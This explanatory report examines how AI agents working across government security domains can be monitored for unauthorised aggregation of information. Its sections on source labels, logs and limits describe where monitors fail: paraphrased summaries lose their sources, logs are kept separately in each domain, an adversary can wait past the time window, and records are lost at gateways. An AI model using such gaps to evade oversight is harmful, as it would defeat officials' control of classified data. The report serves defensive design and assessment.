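# Evidence that AI agents in government are monitored for unauthorised aggregation across security domains

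## What unauthorised aggregation is and why agents make it harder to see

Unauthorised aggregation means combining items of information that are each permitted into a result that the recipient, or the system holding it, is not authorised to have. For example, a maintenance schedule shows which vehicles are in the workshop, a stock list shows which parts have run out, and a calendar gives the date on which a military unit leaves. Someone who has all three knows when the unit will leave and that it will be short of vehicles.

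Governments had rules about aggregation before they had AI agents, and those rules suit a human analyst who combines documents slowly and understands their markings. An agent can combine documents across several networks in seconds, without anyone having asked for that combination. A company that supplies agents to a government therefore has to offer evidence that its monitoring would catch a forbidden combination, and the government has to decide whether to believe it.

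### Agents, domains and the people who answer for them

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses what to read and which tools to use. Its parts are the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and a planning workflow, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote jointly and published in May 2026. Designers intend agents to run without continuous human intervention, and some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task. Memory lets an agent use something it read on Monday in an answer it writes on Friday.

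A security domain is a set of systems and data under one security policy and one authority. An unclassified office network and a Secret network are separate domains, and so are two unclassified networks that different authorities run under different policies. A cross-domain agent is an agent, or a group of agents passing work to each other, that draws on data from more than one domain.

Any movement of data between domains is a cross-domain transfer. At higher classifications, transfers normally pass through a guarded gateway. The UK government's *Guidance 1.5* (2024), written for security advisers, requires such gateways for all electronic information that enters or leaves SECRET systems. A gateway can inspect each message, but a filter that keeps no history of transfers cannot detect whether a message reveals something sensitive when combined with earlier ones.

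The provider is the company that supplies or runs the agents and offers evidence about them. An assessor independent of the provider examines that evidence and reports on it. The authorising official, a government officer, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and permit the system to operate. The provider usually knows most about the agents, while the official bears the consequences, and each may well be unable to see some of the domains involved.

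### When a collection is more sensitive than its parts

The legal basis for treating a combination as a problem is classification by compilation, the rule that a collection can be classified higher than any item in it because of what the items reveal together. In the United States, the rule is in section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) on classified national security information. Its wording carries over from the previous order, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. NASA's version of the rule is in the section *Compilation* (2013) of the Code of Federal Regulations, which defines compilations as "an aggregate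 of pre-existing unclassified items of information".

This wording makes it hard to build a monitor. Volume alone does not meet the test, so ten thousand maintenance records stay unclassified if they reveal only maintenance. The compilation has to reveal a relationship between items, and software cannot identify a relationship from the labels when every label is "unclassified". Officials *may* classify a compilation but do not have to, so someone with classification authority has to decide that a given combination is sensitive and record the decision, usually in a security classification guide. Until then, a monitor has no definition of what to report. Because its networks hold a large volume of data, the US Navy has told its classifiers to consider compilation when they update these guides, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

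An old objection to classifying a collection of unclassified items is that an adversary can collect and combine the same items, so classifying the total protects nothing and it would be better to classify whichever item gives the secret away. This objection is hard to answer when the items are public. It is weaker inside government, where much unclassified information is unpublished and held in separate systems that no outsider can read together. That separation is partly why it is reasonable to leave the items unclassified, and an agent with accounts on all of the systems removes it.

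Under the UK government's *Guidance 1.5*, by contrast, combining data will not usually change the classification of the components, and the dataset as a whole should not usually need a higher one. The guidance distinguishes aggregation by accumulation, meaning volume, from aggregation by association, meaning links between data points. A new piece of data formed through associations may need a higher classification. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024), which sorts information into OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, adds that aggregated sets of OFFICIAL data may warrant additional controls. Under the guidance, departments can also add markings, apply stronger technical controls, or process the sensitive part on a higher-tier system.

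The British text fits agents better than the American one in one respect, because it expressly covers new data created by combining datasets, and agents produce new text. An assessor working under British policy would look first at the agent's output, and might find that the source datasets are all marked correctly and need no change.

Australia's equivalent is the Protective Security Policy Framework. The Australian Government's *Policy amendment* notice records stronger guidance on aggregated and integrated information in what was then Policy 8, intended to help government bodies deal with the "uniquely compounded risks" of storing cumulative data. The framework now comes out annually. The current release dates from 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Government's *PSPF Annual Release* (2026), and the Department of Home Affairs lists updated information controls and training on AI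 use among the changes in that release.

The US Army has turned the principle into a working procedure. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, issued the U.S. Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025) in January of that year. The office that is combining the data leads a process of six steps:

1. identify the risks, and list the data involved and the intended uses
2. assess and rank those risks
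3. determine how sensitive the combined data is
4. check the intended uses against the protections, and conclude a data protection agreement
5. put the protections in place
6. monitor continuously and reassess every year.

If the protections don't work, the office goes back to the first step. If officials disagree about how sensitive a combination is, the question goes to an Army-wide board.

The procedure works best when somebody knows about the combination in advance. An agent chooses its sources during a task, so anyone listing them beforehand can only list everything the agent could reach, and for a capable agent that list may be too long to rank. A system owner may also comply in an easier way, by certifying once a year that the system has a current authority to operate, that the approval process evaluated the objectives of each step, and that controls are in place. This certificate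 is decent evidence that somebody thought about aggregation, but much weaker evidence that a monitor would notice a particular combination on a particular day.

### Four datasets in three domains

An invented example shows how a combination of information can go undetected by monitors that all work as designed. It builds on a hypothetical from Garrett Lee, who sells security products to the public sector for Broadcom. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported Lee's hypothetical in November 2026. In it, an organisation gives an AI system maintenance schedules, supply chain information, equipment readiness data and deployment information, each properly protected. Someone asks which units are most likely to face readiness problems over the next 60 days, and the system answers with an assessment of operational vulnerabilities. "No single document contained that assessment," Lee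 said. He has a commercial interest in the problem, but the reasoning does not depend on his authority.

The invented version spreads the four datasets over three domains. Maintenance schedules and supply stocks are in a logistics domain, unit readiness is in an operations domain, and deployment dates are in a partner domain shared with an allied organisation. Every record is unclassified and may be read alone. Under the single rule in a classification guide, records from any three of the four datasets form a Secret assessment if they concern the same unit and are combined within 30 days. This limit is separate from Lee's 60 days, which is the future period the question covers. None of the three domains is authorised to hold Secret information.

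Each domain has its own agent, and the agents pass summaries to each other. On day 1, the logistics agent reads one unit's maintenance schedule and supply stocks, and writes in a summary that a third of the unit's vehicles will be unavailable until the end of the month. It sends the summary to the operations domain. On day 9, the operations agent combines the summary with the unit's readiness report and tells the partner domain that the unit will need outside transport. On day 22, the partner agent looks up the deployment dates and tells a planner that the unit will arrive on a given date without enough vehicles to move.

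| Domain | Datasets its agent reads | What arrives from elsewhere | Datasets its monitor can count | Datasets behind the agent's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Maintenance schedules, supply stocks | Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Operations | Unit readiness | Summary from logistics | 1 | 3 |
| Partner | Deployment dates | Summary from operations | 1 | 4 |

An alarm set to trigger at three datasets does not go off in any of the three domains, yet the forbidden combination is complete in the operations domain on day 9, before the deployment dates are involved. A monitor that counted each incoming summary as one more dataset would still reach only two in operations and two in the partner domain, because a summary doesn't show how many sources went into it. Each of the four possible combinations of three datasets spans at least two domains, so no domain could detect any of them by monitoring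 only its own data.

The recipient matters as much as the content. The partner agent's final sentence would be ordinary staff work in a planning office cleared for Secret, on a system approved for Secret. A monitor therefore has to track both what information was combined and where the result went.

### Why an agent is harder to watch than an analyst

Several of the risks that the six agencies describe apply to this example. Agents may start secondary tasks, create sub-agents and follow long delegation chains that their operators cannot always see. When planning, retrieval and execution agents each work within a limited scope, the logs are fragmented, so it is hard to reconstruct which step led to an outcome. The tools an agent uses may run outside the system's monitoring boundary. Agents can also work faster than people can follow, so a human reviewer may not read the first summary until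 after the agent has sent the third.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that an agent with access to documents may still draw on its model's internal knowledge, often without clearly marking this in the output. If the agent combines information into a sensitive conclusion, one piece of that information might therefore appear in no access log, because the agent never fetched it. The agencies add that identical prompts can lead to different actions, so an investigator who repeats a suspicious request may not get the same result.

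Rewording also makes aggregation harder to detect. A filter that looks for copied text, document markings or dataset names will find little in a sentence that an agent composed from scratch. When a person combines documents, that person is part of the safeguard. The Cabinet Office makes individuals accountable for their own security decisions and requires that they receive training, and a trained analyst may stop on realising what the papers reveal together. The six agencies caution that governance mechanisms designed for human actors do not always carry over to autonomous agents.

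In principle, a well-instrumented agent is easier to audit than an analyst, because it has to request each document and send each message through software that can log it, whereas an analyst's train of thought leaves no record. In the example, however, each of the three domains could keep a faultless log and the problem would remain, because nobody holds all three logs together.

### Deployment and advice pull apart

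The question has become pressing because the US defence department, which now calls itself the War Department, is bringing commercial AI onto its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) dates the announcement to 1 May 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) explained that some early reports give a lower number because Oracle joined later that day, after the first press release had listed seven firms.

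The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are security grades for the department's cloud systems. Level 6 holds information up to Secret, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. The department expects the technology to "streamline data synthesis", improve understanding of a situation and support decisions in complex operations. Data synthesis is aggregation, so the department is buying the ability that creates the risk. A monitor that blocked all aggregation would defeat the purpose of the purchase.

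It is less clear how many *agents* already work on classified networks. The War Department wrote of "AI capabilities" for those networks. Its figures for agents cover GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, where 1.3 million people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. By July the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, cited 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The lower number of agents may reflect a narrower count.

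Stanley also said that the department was looking at taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, which suggests that much of its use was still below them. Yet the same article, citing Defense One, reports that the platform already hosts several companies' products at Levels 6 and 7. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that at the end of August, after months of security testing, the department added an OpenAI product to the tools approved for unclassified work. The safest reading is that agents are in mass use for unclassified work, that contracts for classified networks are in place, and that the public has little information about what runs on those networks. In a July letter, Senator Warren questioned how much the department tells Congress and the public about the use of these tools.

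Classification may also come to rely on AI. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the department launched a pilot on 7 October 2026 that uses AI to manage its classification processes. According to the memo behind the pilot, outdated procedures cause "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. If AI helps decide which combinations of information are sensitive and other AI combines the information, an assessor will want to know whether both can make the same mistake.

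The six agencies, by contrast, advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They warn that security tools for agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature, and that a compromised agent can misuse legitimate access while its audit logs look normal. They add that agentic systems are attractive targets because of how much information they gather. For organisations that go ahead, the agencies recommend deploying agentic AI in phases, expanding its access and autonomy as evaluation justifies, and keeping unified audit logs of exchanges between agents.

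One of the six agencies, the US National Security Agency, belongs to the defence department, so the disagreement is partly within the department. It is mostly about the risks of waiting. The department's leadership fears falling behind an adversary, and the agencies fear depending on systems that nobody can yet audit properly. The agencies know that agents already support mission-critical work in defence, and their recommendations cannot stop a programme. An authorising official who departs from those recommendations needs a reason, and good evidence about monitoring would be part of it.

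### The claim a provider has to support

"Our agents are monitored" is too vague to test. A claim that an assessor can examine has to name the forbidden combinations, the agents and domains it covers, the routes by which data can pass between them, the person who receives the report and the time allowed. For the invented example it would read roughly as follows:

> An incident occurs when records about one unit from any three of the four datasets come together within 30 days in any output, message or memory of the listed agents that is not authorised for Secret. Over the stated period, the monitoring detected each incident and reported it to the responsible security officer within the stated time, except for a stated proportion of misses.

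The claim should include the exception because no monitor catches everything, and an official cannot accept a risk if the provider has not stated its size. The claim also needs the words "message or memory" because, in the example, the combination was complete in the operations agent's message on day 9, and a monitor that checked only final answers to human users would have found it thirteen days late.

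Prevention, unlike detection, means that no such combination reaches an unauthorised recipient or system. A provider can detect without preventing if the alert arrives after the planner has read the sentence. The alert cannot undo the disclosure, but it lets officials contain it and close the route. A provider can also prevent without detecting, for example where the domains are not connected, or where a gateway drops messages without recording that it did.

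The two claims also need different evidence. To support prevention, a provider has to show that every route is closed or checked before delivery. To support detection, it has to show that the monitor would have reported a combination if one had occurred. Six months without an alert is not enough, because there would also be no alerts if the monitor could not detect combinations.

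## What theory says a monitor can and cannot detect

A monitor that checks one access at a time, as ordinary access control does, would report nothing at any point in the logistics example. Database security researchers described this weakness in the 1970s, and later work produced a partial remedy. In this approach, the monitor tracks the sources of each piece of text and what each recipient already has, and compares both with a written list of forbidden combinations.

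### Rules that check one access at a time

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) laid the foundations of the best-known formal model for protecting classified data. In the model, every file has a classification, and every user or program has a clearance. A program may read a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification. It may write to a file only if that file's classification is at least as high as that of every file it reads. The second rule keeps a program from copying a Secret paragraph into an unclassified document.

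Labels can also carry categories, such as the name of a project, and a reader then needs clearance for every category on the file. When a program combines several files, the result usually gets the highest classification among them and all their categories. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* explains the mathematics behind this practice. The labels form a lattice, so any two labels have a lowest label that covers both.

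Every record in the logistics example is unclassified, so the highest classification among any of them is "unclassified". On day 9 the operations agent may read the logistics summary, may read the readiness report, and may write to the partner domain. The rules permit each step and give the resulting message the label "unclassified", although the classification guide makes it Secret. If s stands for sensitivity and A for a set of records, the problem is that the following can be true:

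> s(A) > max { s(a) : a ∈ A }

A set of datasets can be more sensitive than its most sensitive member. The three datasets behind the message of day 9 are each Unclassified, but together they are Secret. Enforcing the two rules more strictly would not help, because they use only the highest sensitivity among the individual datasets.

### Inference and aggregation in databases

A 1996 *NCSC Technical Report* by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues reviewed research on inference and aggregation for the US National Computer Security Center. They define inference as authorised users deducing information above their clearance from data they are allowed to see. Aggregation concerns collections that officials have classified by compilation. Inference is therefore the danger, and rules about aggregates often help defend against it.

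The American report distinguishes accumulation from association, much as the British guidance does. The traditional example of accumulation, which the report calls *cardinal aggregation*, is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. In an example of association, or *data association*, an employee's name and a salary figure may each be unclassified, but the fact that this employee earns that salary is sensitive. The rule in the logistics example concerns association because it depends on different kinds of records about the same unit.

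Database designers deal with association by storing the names in one table, the salaries in another, and the link between them in a third table with a higher classification. This works if people can do their jobs without the link, but in the logistics example the link is the unit's name, which mechanics, storekeepers and movement planners all need on their records.

Limits on quantity are harder to monitor. Ashby and colleagues describe a list of Army organisations that is classified as a whole, although information about each organisation is not, and report difficulty getting anyone to say how many entries may appear together. The number may also be the wrong test, since a short list of communications units might reveal as much about fighting strength as a long list of combat units. Some researchers considered rules about quantity fundamentally unsound.

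Information can also leak through a series of harmless questions. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) demonstrated this for databases that release only counts and totals. Its example has records on 12 university employees, and the query program refuses any question that matches fewer than two people or more than ten, so nobody can ask directly for the salary of Dodd, the only female computer science professor. But a questioner can ask for the total salary of all five women ($90,000) and of the four women who are not computer science professors ($75,000). The difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary.

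The questioner needs a new formula of this kind for each person, but a *general tracker* is a single formula that works for the whole database. In this example, "male" is one. The men earn $104,000 and the women $90,000, so all 12 people earn $194,000. The men plus Dodd earn $119,000. The total for the women plus Dodd is still $90,000, because she is already one of them. Adding the last two totals and subtracting $194,000 gives Dodd's $15,000 again. Almost all databases have a general tracker, and it is usually easy to find. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on the size of the groups would make a database useless for statistics and still not protect the individual records.

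A monitor that examined each query alone would approve all of them, because the subtraction takes place outside the database. To detect the attack, the monitor would need a record of which people each earlier answer covered. A label naming only the dataset would be too coarse, because every answer comes from the same dataset.

For this reason Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, treat inference controls as a separate safeguard. Access controls regulate who may read or write a dataset, flow controls regulate where its values may go, and inference controls deal with what a user can deduce from a series of answers. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, give a general definition of failure. A user starts with a set of known items, some perhaps from outside the database, and adds to it with each query. Security fails as soon as the set includes an item the user is not permitted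 to know. A monitor can apply that definition only if it keeps a history for each user.

### Access that depends on earlier access

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) sets out an access rule that depends on what a user has already read. The policy comes from finance, where an analyst with inside knowledge of one oil company must not advise its competitor. It groups companies' datasets into conflict-of-interest classes, such as one for oil companies and another for banks. A new analyst may open any dataset. After that, the analyst may read more about the same company or open a dataset in a class they have not yet touched, but may not open a competitor's dataset. To enforce this, the system keeps a matrix of users and files that records who has read what.

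Brewer and Nash argue that the Bell–LaPadula model cannot correctly represent the Chinese Wall policy. If an analyst falls ill, a manager who wants a colleague to take over the files has to know what that colleague has already read, and a clearance does not record this. Their formal argument is disputed. Sandhu (1992) enforced the policy with a lattice of labels in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, and a later book chapter, *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, mentions a major flaw that Lin found in the original proof. Whatever the notation, the system still has to track what each person has read.

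Ashby and colleagues note that the Chinese Wall is not strictly an aggregation rule, because two competitors' files are no more sensitive together than apart. It would also forbid too much in the logistics example. If officials put the four datasets into one conflict class, each agent could read only one of them, which would block all six pairs even though the classification guide permits every pair. An agent's access history is still useful here, but the rule applied to it has to cover sets of three datasets.

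Brewer and Nash also closed two loopholes that agents reopen. In the first, one analyst could read an oil company's file and copy from it into a bank's file, where a second analyst, who advises a competing oil company, would find it. The logistics agent's summary travels in much the same way. Brewer and Nash therefore bar anyone from writing to one company's dataset while able to read another company's unsanitised information. Sanitising information disguises which company it came from. They also warn against counting each program that a person runs as a separate reader, because the person could then open competing files through different programs. An agent that starts three sub-agents creates this situation, so the sub-agents need a common history.

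### Labels that name their sources

A strict ban on writing would stop agents from passing work to each other at all. A monitor can instead let information move, provided that a list of its sources moves with it. This is a form of information-flow control, and for the logistics example it would work as follows:

1. Each record gets a label with its dataset, the unit it concerns and the date on which an agent read it.
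2. Whatever an agent writes gets the labels of everything that the agent had available when it wrote.
3. For each recipient, whether a person or an agent, the monitor keeps a history of the labels received.
4. Before each delivery, the monitor adds the new labels to the recipient's history and compares the total with the list of forbidden combinations. If the total contains one and the recipient is not authorised to have it, the monitor reports the delivery or stops it.

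| Day | Step | Sources after the step | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistics agent writes its summary | Maintenance, stocks | Permitted |
| 9 | Operations agent opens the summary | Maintenance, stocks | Permitted |
| 9 | Operations agent requests the readiness report | Maintenance, stocks, readiness | Forbidden |
| 9 | Operations agent writes to the partner domain | Maintenance, stocks, readiness | Forbidden |
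| 22 | Partner agent looks up deployment dates and answers the planner | All four | Forbidden |

The monitor can raise an alert when the operations agent requests the readiness report, before any forbidden message exists. If it refuses the request, it also prevents the combination. It succeeds where the three separate monitors failed because the summary arrives labelled with its two sources.

The history matters when no single message contains the whole combination. Suppose the logistics agent sends its summary straight to the planner on day 3, and the operations agent sends the planner the readiness report on day 9. The planner's history then contains three sources, although neither message does.

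A readiness report that reached the planner on day 40 would fall outside the 30-day limit, and someone who knew the limit could avoid detection by waiting. Ashby and colleagues similarly criticised auditing because a patient adversary can defeat it by gathering data slowly. A longer limit makes this harder, but requires the monitor to store more history and produces more alarms about outdated combinations.

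The idea of using a record of past access to trigger a response is more than thirty years old. LOCK Data Views, a US project that Ashby and colleagues describe, kept files on the data that users with low clearances had already accessed. When the total became sensitive, the system could raise the clearance of the querying process, or raise the classification of either the answer or the file. Raising the classification of the answer comes closest to what the logistics example needs, because the source records can stay unclassified for everyone else.

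*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies flow control to present-day agents through a system called SEAgent. SEAgent attaches security attributes to each agent, tool and document database, and uses a graph to track information as it passes between agents. It follows written policies to allow a path through the graph, block it or refer it to the user. Ji, Wu and colleagues assume that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to. The logistics example involves no attack, so officials would have to add rules about combinations that arise in ordinary work.

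Source labels are weakest when applied to an agent's output. A conventional database program can calculate which records went into a total, but a language model does not produce a reliable record of which parts of its input shaped a sentence, so the safe choice is to assume that all of them did. Under that assumption, once the operations agent had read the summary and the readiness report, even telling the partner domain the time of a meeting would set off an alarm. An agent with a long memory would soon attach every source to every sentence.

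Operators can clear the agent's memory between tasks, which makes the agent less useful. They can also have a second program estimate which sources a sentence actually draws on, but each time that program wrongly drops a source, the monitor may miss a combination. An assessor should find out which method a provider uses before looking at its alarm rate, because a low rate may mean either that little went wrong or that the program drops sources too readily.

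### What it costs to write the rules

The classification guide in the example needs only one line for its four datasets. An organisation with 40 datasets has 780 possible pairs, 9,880 possible triples and 91,390 possible sets of four. Reviewing the triples alone, at ten minutes each, would take an official about 1,650 hours, or more than 40 working weeks.

Officials can shorten the list by entering only the smallest forbidden sets. If three datasets are Secret when combined, any larger collection that includes them is at least Secret too, and needs its own entry only if its classification is higher still. Lin, whose work Ashby and colleagues summarise, called such a minimal set a *simple aggregate*. It is classified higher than any of its members, and none of its smaller subsets has that property.

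Lin also worked out a method that needs no monitor. Given a list of simple aggregates, an official can find a few items such that every aggregate contains at least one of them, and classify only those items at the higher level. In the logistics example, raising one dataset to Secret is not enough, because the other three still form a forbidden combination, but raising any two would break up all four combinations. However, none of the three domains is allowed to hold Secret information, so the workshop might lose access to its own maintenance schedule. Detection avoids this problem because it doesn't restrict the ordinary use of each dataset.

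No method produces the list automatically. Ashby and colleagues leave it entirely to the data owner to identify aggregates, because people can define an aggregate in almost any way to protect almost any fact. They advise owners to establish first which information needs protection. In the example, that would be the fact that a unit will arrive without enough vehicles to move. An official who starts from such facts has far fewer items to consider than the 9,880 triples, but still has to think of every combination that would reveal each fact.

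### Authorisation along a chain of agents

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) examines the problem for groups of AI agents. Tallam, who works for Kamiwaza AI, uses *authorisation propagation* to mean keeping permissions valid along a whole chain of agents. This is still necessary even if no attacker can trick any of the agents, because the chain itself creates new combinations of information and new recipients.

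Tallam represents a workflow as a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point. Each point is an action by an agent, which retrieves, transforms, synthesises or returns data. Each arrow shows data passing from one action to another. In the logistics example, anyone who followed the arrows backwards from the planner's answer would arrive at four retrievals, one for each dataset. The question about aggregation then takes a simple form:

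> f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ) → r

Suppose agents have permission to read each of the resources d₁ to dⱼ, and a function f combines them into a result r. The question is whether the person who made the request is authorised to have r. With agents, f is a neural network whose behaviour nobody has formally specified. The list of resources may not exist in advance, and the person who receives r may not know what went into it.

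The common forms of access control do not resolve this question. Role-based control gives permissions to job roles. Attribute-based control uses properties of the user, the file and the circumstances, but decides each access separately. Relationship-based control, which originated in Google's Zanzibar system, uses a graph of how users and files are connected. Tallam considers it the closest to what agents need, but it has no built-in way to link several accesses and limit their combination. Any of these methods could approve every read in the logistics example.

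Tallam derives seven requirements for any adequate system, which also cover delegation between agents and permissions that change while a task is running.

| Tallam's requirement | Application to the logistics example |
|---|---|
| R1. Each agent has its own identity and limited permissions | The operations agent does not use an account that staff share |
| R2. Delegation is explicit, limited and open to audit | A record shows for whom the partner agent acts and on which task |
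| R3. The system checks authority at every retrieval | The lookup on day 22 needs authority that is valid on day 22 |
| R4. Officials can write rules about combinations, and the system enforces them before it returns a result | The rule about any three datasets applies before the message leaves on day 9 |
| R5. One self-contained record holds the whole authorisation history of a workflow | If the agents work on a single request, one record leads from the answer to all four datasets |
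| R6. The time at which authority is checked is a policy decision | Officials decide whether a permission withdrawn on day 15 affects the answer on day 22 |
| R7. After a violation, the system can find every result that derives from it | An investigator who starts from the message of day 9 can find the planner's answer |

R4 and R5 matter most for aggregation. R4 calls for the forbidden list and the check before delivery. R5 calls for a record that an independent reviewer could judge without rerunning the workflow or looking up current permissions. An assessor could use that record as evidence. A filter that blocked a message but recorded nothing could satisfy R4 and still leave the assessor with little to examine.

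R5 has a gap, however, when the agents are working on separate requests. If staff in the three domains made requests on days 1, 9 and 22, there would be three workflows. Each could have a complete record of its own accesses, but no record would name all four datasets unless each summary was passed to the next workflow with a list of its sources. A monitor therefore needs the history for each recipient as well as a record for each workflow.

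*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why such a gap is easy to overlook. It distinguishes the delegation graph, which shows who passed authority to whom, from the provenance graph, which shows where information came from and where it can go. In the logistics example, the provenance graph contains the forbidden combination, but the delegation graph may be faultless because each agent acts for a person who had the right to instruct it. The paper reviews 89 sources and names limits on aggregation as one of the two principal unresolved gaps.

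Tallam agrees that the problem is "genuinely unsolved in the general case". The seven requirements are conditions any adequate system has to meet, but Tallam does not offer a complete design or a proof that meeting them would be enough. Designers can let reviewers inspect the contributing sources afterwards, restrict which combinations agents may form, and track which results depend on which inputs, as the experimental monitor PCAS does.

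### The limits of detection and a fair standard

Source labels can guarantee that a monitor will report every combination on its list, provided that every protected record has a label, labels travel with the data on every route, and each output gets the labels of everything the agent had available. Under these conditions, protected data can reach a recipient only together with its label. If the monitor works as designed and still misses a combination, part of the combination came from outside the labelled data, a label was lost on the way, or nobody had listed the combination.

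Ashby and colleagues rule out a general solution to inference because no system can account for what people already know and how they reason. Researchers often set this problem aside by assuming that users know only what is in the database. But a planner who hears over lunch that the unit's vehicles are in the workshop needs only two more datasets to complete the inference, and the monitor will permit both. An agent's model can likewise supply the missing item from its training. A refusal can also reveal information. Ashby and colleagues say that people draw inferences from the absence of data, and a planner who suddenly cannot open a readiness report may guess why.

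If the surrounding software attaches the labels, a paraphrased summary keeps the record of its sources. The text can lose that record when it leaves the software, for example if a clerk retypes the summary into an email or a gateway forwards the text without the label. It then enters the next domain as a new document with no recorded sources.

A monitor that checks against a list of forbidden combinations cannot detect one that nobody listed. A provider could have a language model judge whether each message looks sensitive, and this might catch some cases that officials had overlooked. But without a definition of a forbidden combination, nobody could count how many the model had missed.

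These limits rule out a claim that a monitor detects all unauthorised aggregation, but a narrower claim can still be tested fairly. Ashby and colleagues found no general mechanism against aggregation, but they found measures that protect specific aggregates once someone has defined them. They also describe a logical method by Cuppens that proves whether a system's specification protects data as its policy requires, provided that the policy defines the aggregate beforehand. A monitor can likewise be judged against a list of aggregates defined in advance. Each test case then has a right answer, and an assessor can count how many the monitor misses.

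A list also makes it easier to assign responsibility. The provider is responsible if the monitor misses a listed combination on a route that the provider claimed to cover. The officials who maintain the classification guide are responsible for combinations missing from the list, and the authorising official accepts the risk from what planners may hear over lunch.

A provider that writes its own list can abuse this standard by keeping the list short and easy, so the list should come from the authority that classifies the data.

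## What logs must record to reveal an aggregation

A monitor can compare an agent's work with a list of forbidden combinations only if the logs show which records went into each output and who received it. Ordinary system logs cover part of this, such as which account opened which file, but they rarely connect a sentence that an agent writes in one domain with the records that another agent read in a different domain more than a week earlier. A provenance record is a log that links an output to every item, agent and delegation that contributed to it.

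### Three logs of the same events

In the logistics example, the three domains might keep the following logs. Every entry is accurate.

```
LOGISTICS DOMAIN
Day 1   agent L  read      maintenance schedule, unit 7  Unclassified  permitted
Day 1   agent L  read      supply stocks, unit 7         Unclassified  permitted
Day 1   agent L  sent      message 4410 to operations    Unclassified  permitted
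```

```
OPERATIONS DOMAIN
Day 9   agent O  opened    inbox item 87                 Unclassified  permitted
Day 9   agent O  read      readiness report, unit 7      Unclassified  permitted
Day 9   agent O  sent      message 2203 to partner       Unclassified  permitted
```

```
PARTNER DOMAIN
Day 22  agent P  opened    inbox item 15                 Unclassified  permitted
Day 22  agent P  read      deployment dates, unit 7      Unclassified  permitted
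Day 22  agent P  answered  planner                       Unclassified  permitted
```

A reviewer in the operations domain would find one dataset and one inbox item, number 87. Logistics sent that message as number 4410, but neither log contains both numbers.

Now suppose all three agents are working on one transport plan, and the software stamps every log entry with the plan's workflow identifier, W-17. A monitor with access to the three logs can pick out the W-17 entries, put them in order and count the datasets.

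| Day | Domain | Event | Datasets read under W-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistics | Read maintenance schedule | 1 |
| 1 | Logistics | Read supply stocks | 2 |
| 1 | Logistics | Sent message 4410 | 2 |
| 9 | Operations | Opened message 4410 as inbox item 87 | 2 |
| 9 | Operations | Read readiness report | 3 |
| 9 | Operations | Sent message 2203 | 3 |
| 22 | Partner | Opened message 2203 as inbox item 15 | 3 |
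| 22 | Partner | Read deployment dates | 4 |
| 22 | Partner | Answered the planner | 4 |

The third dataset becomes visible on day 9, before message 2203 leaves the operations domain.

A workflow identifier, however, shows only that the agents read three datasets during the same piece of work, not that all three went into one message. It also fails if staff open a separate task in each domain, so the log should also link each output to its direct inputs. Message 2203 would link to inbox item 87 and the readiness report, item 87 to message 4410, and message 4410 to the maintenance schedule and the supply stocks. An investigator could then trace message 2203 back to all three datasets, however staff had divided up the tasks.

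### The fields and the questions they answer

The table lists the fields of a provenance record, with the entry that each would have for message 2203.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for message 2203 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When did this happen? | Day 9, 10:42, from a synchronised clock |
| Agent | Which agent acted? | Agent O, under its own identity |
| Person | For whom did it act? | The transport officer in operations |
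| Delegation chain | Who passed on the task, and with what limits? | Transport officer to agent O, to read and send, until day 30 |
| Items read | Which records, with which label, from which domain? | Readiness report, unit 7, Unclassified, operations |
| Purpose | Why did the agent need them? | Transport plan W-17 |
| Context and memory | What else did the agent have available when it wrote? | Inbox item 87, no stored memories |
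| Transfer | What crossed the gateway, and under which number on each side? | Left as message 2203, arrived as partner item 15 |
| Output | What did the agent produce, and from what? | Fingerprint of the text; maintenance, stocks, readiness |
| Recipient | Who received it, and what may they hold? | Partner domain, Unclassified only |
| Policy decision | Which rule did the monitor apply, and with what result? | Three-dataset rule, version 3: forbidden, reported |

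All three domains have to use the same name for the unit in the "items read" field. If the workshop uses a depot code instead, a monitor may count three datasets about three different units.

Software can also fill in the log's field for the person incorrectly. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen with sub-agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The parent agent writes the sub-agent's instructions, and the software delivers them as a message from the user, as it did in the paper's 78 sub-agent transcripts. A log that took the person's name from the latest "user" message would therefore record an agent as the person. Taking the name from the original login and passing it down the delegation chain is safer.

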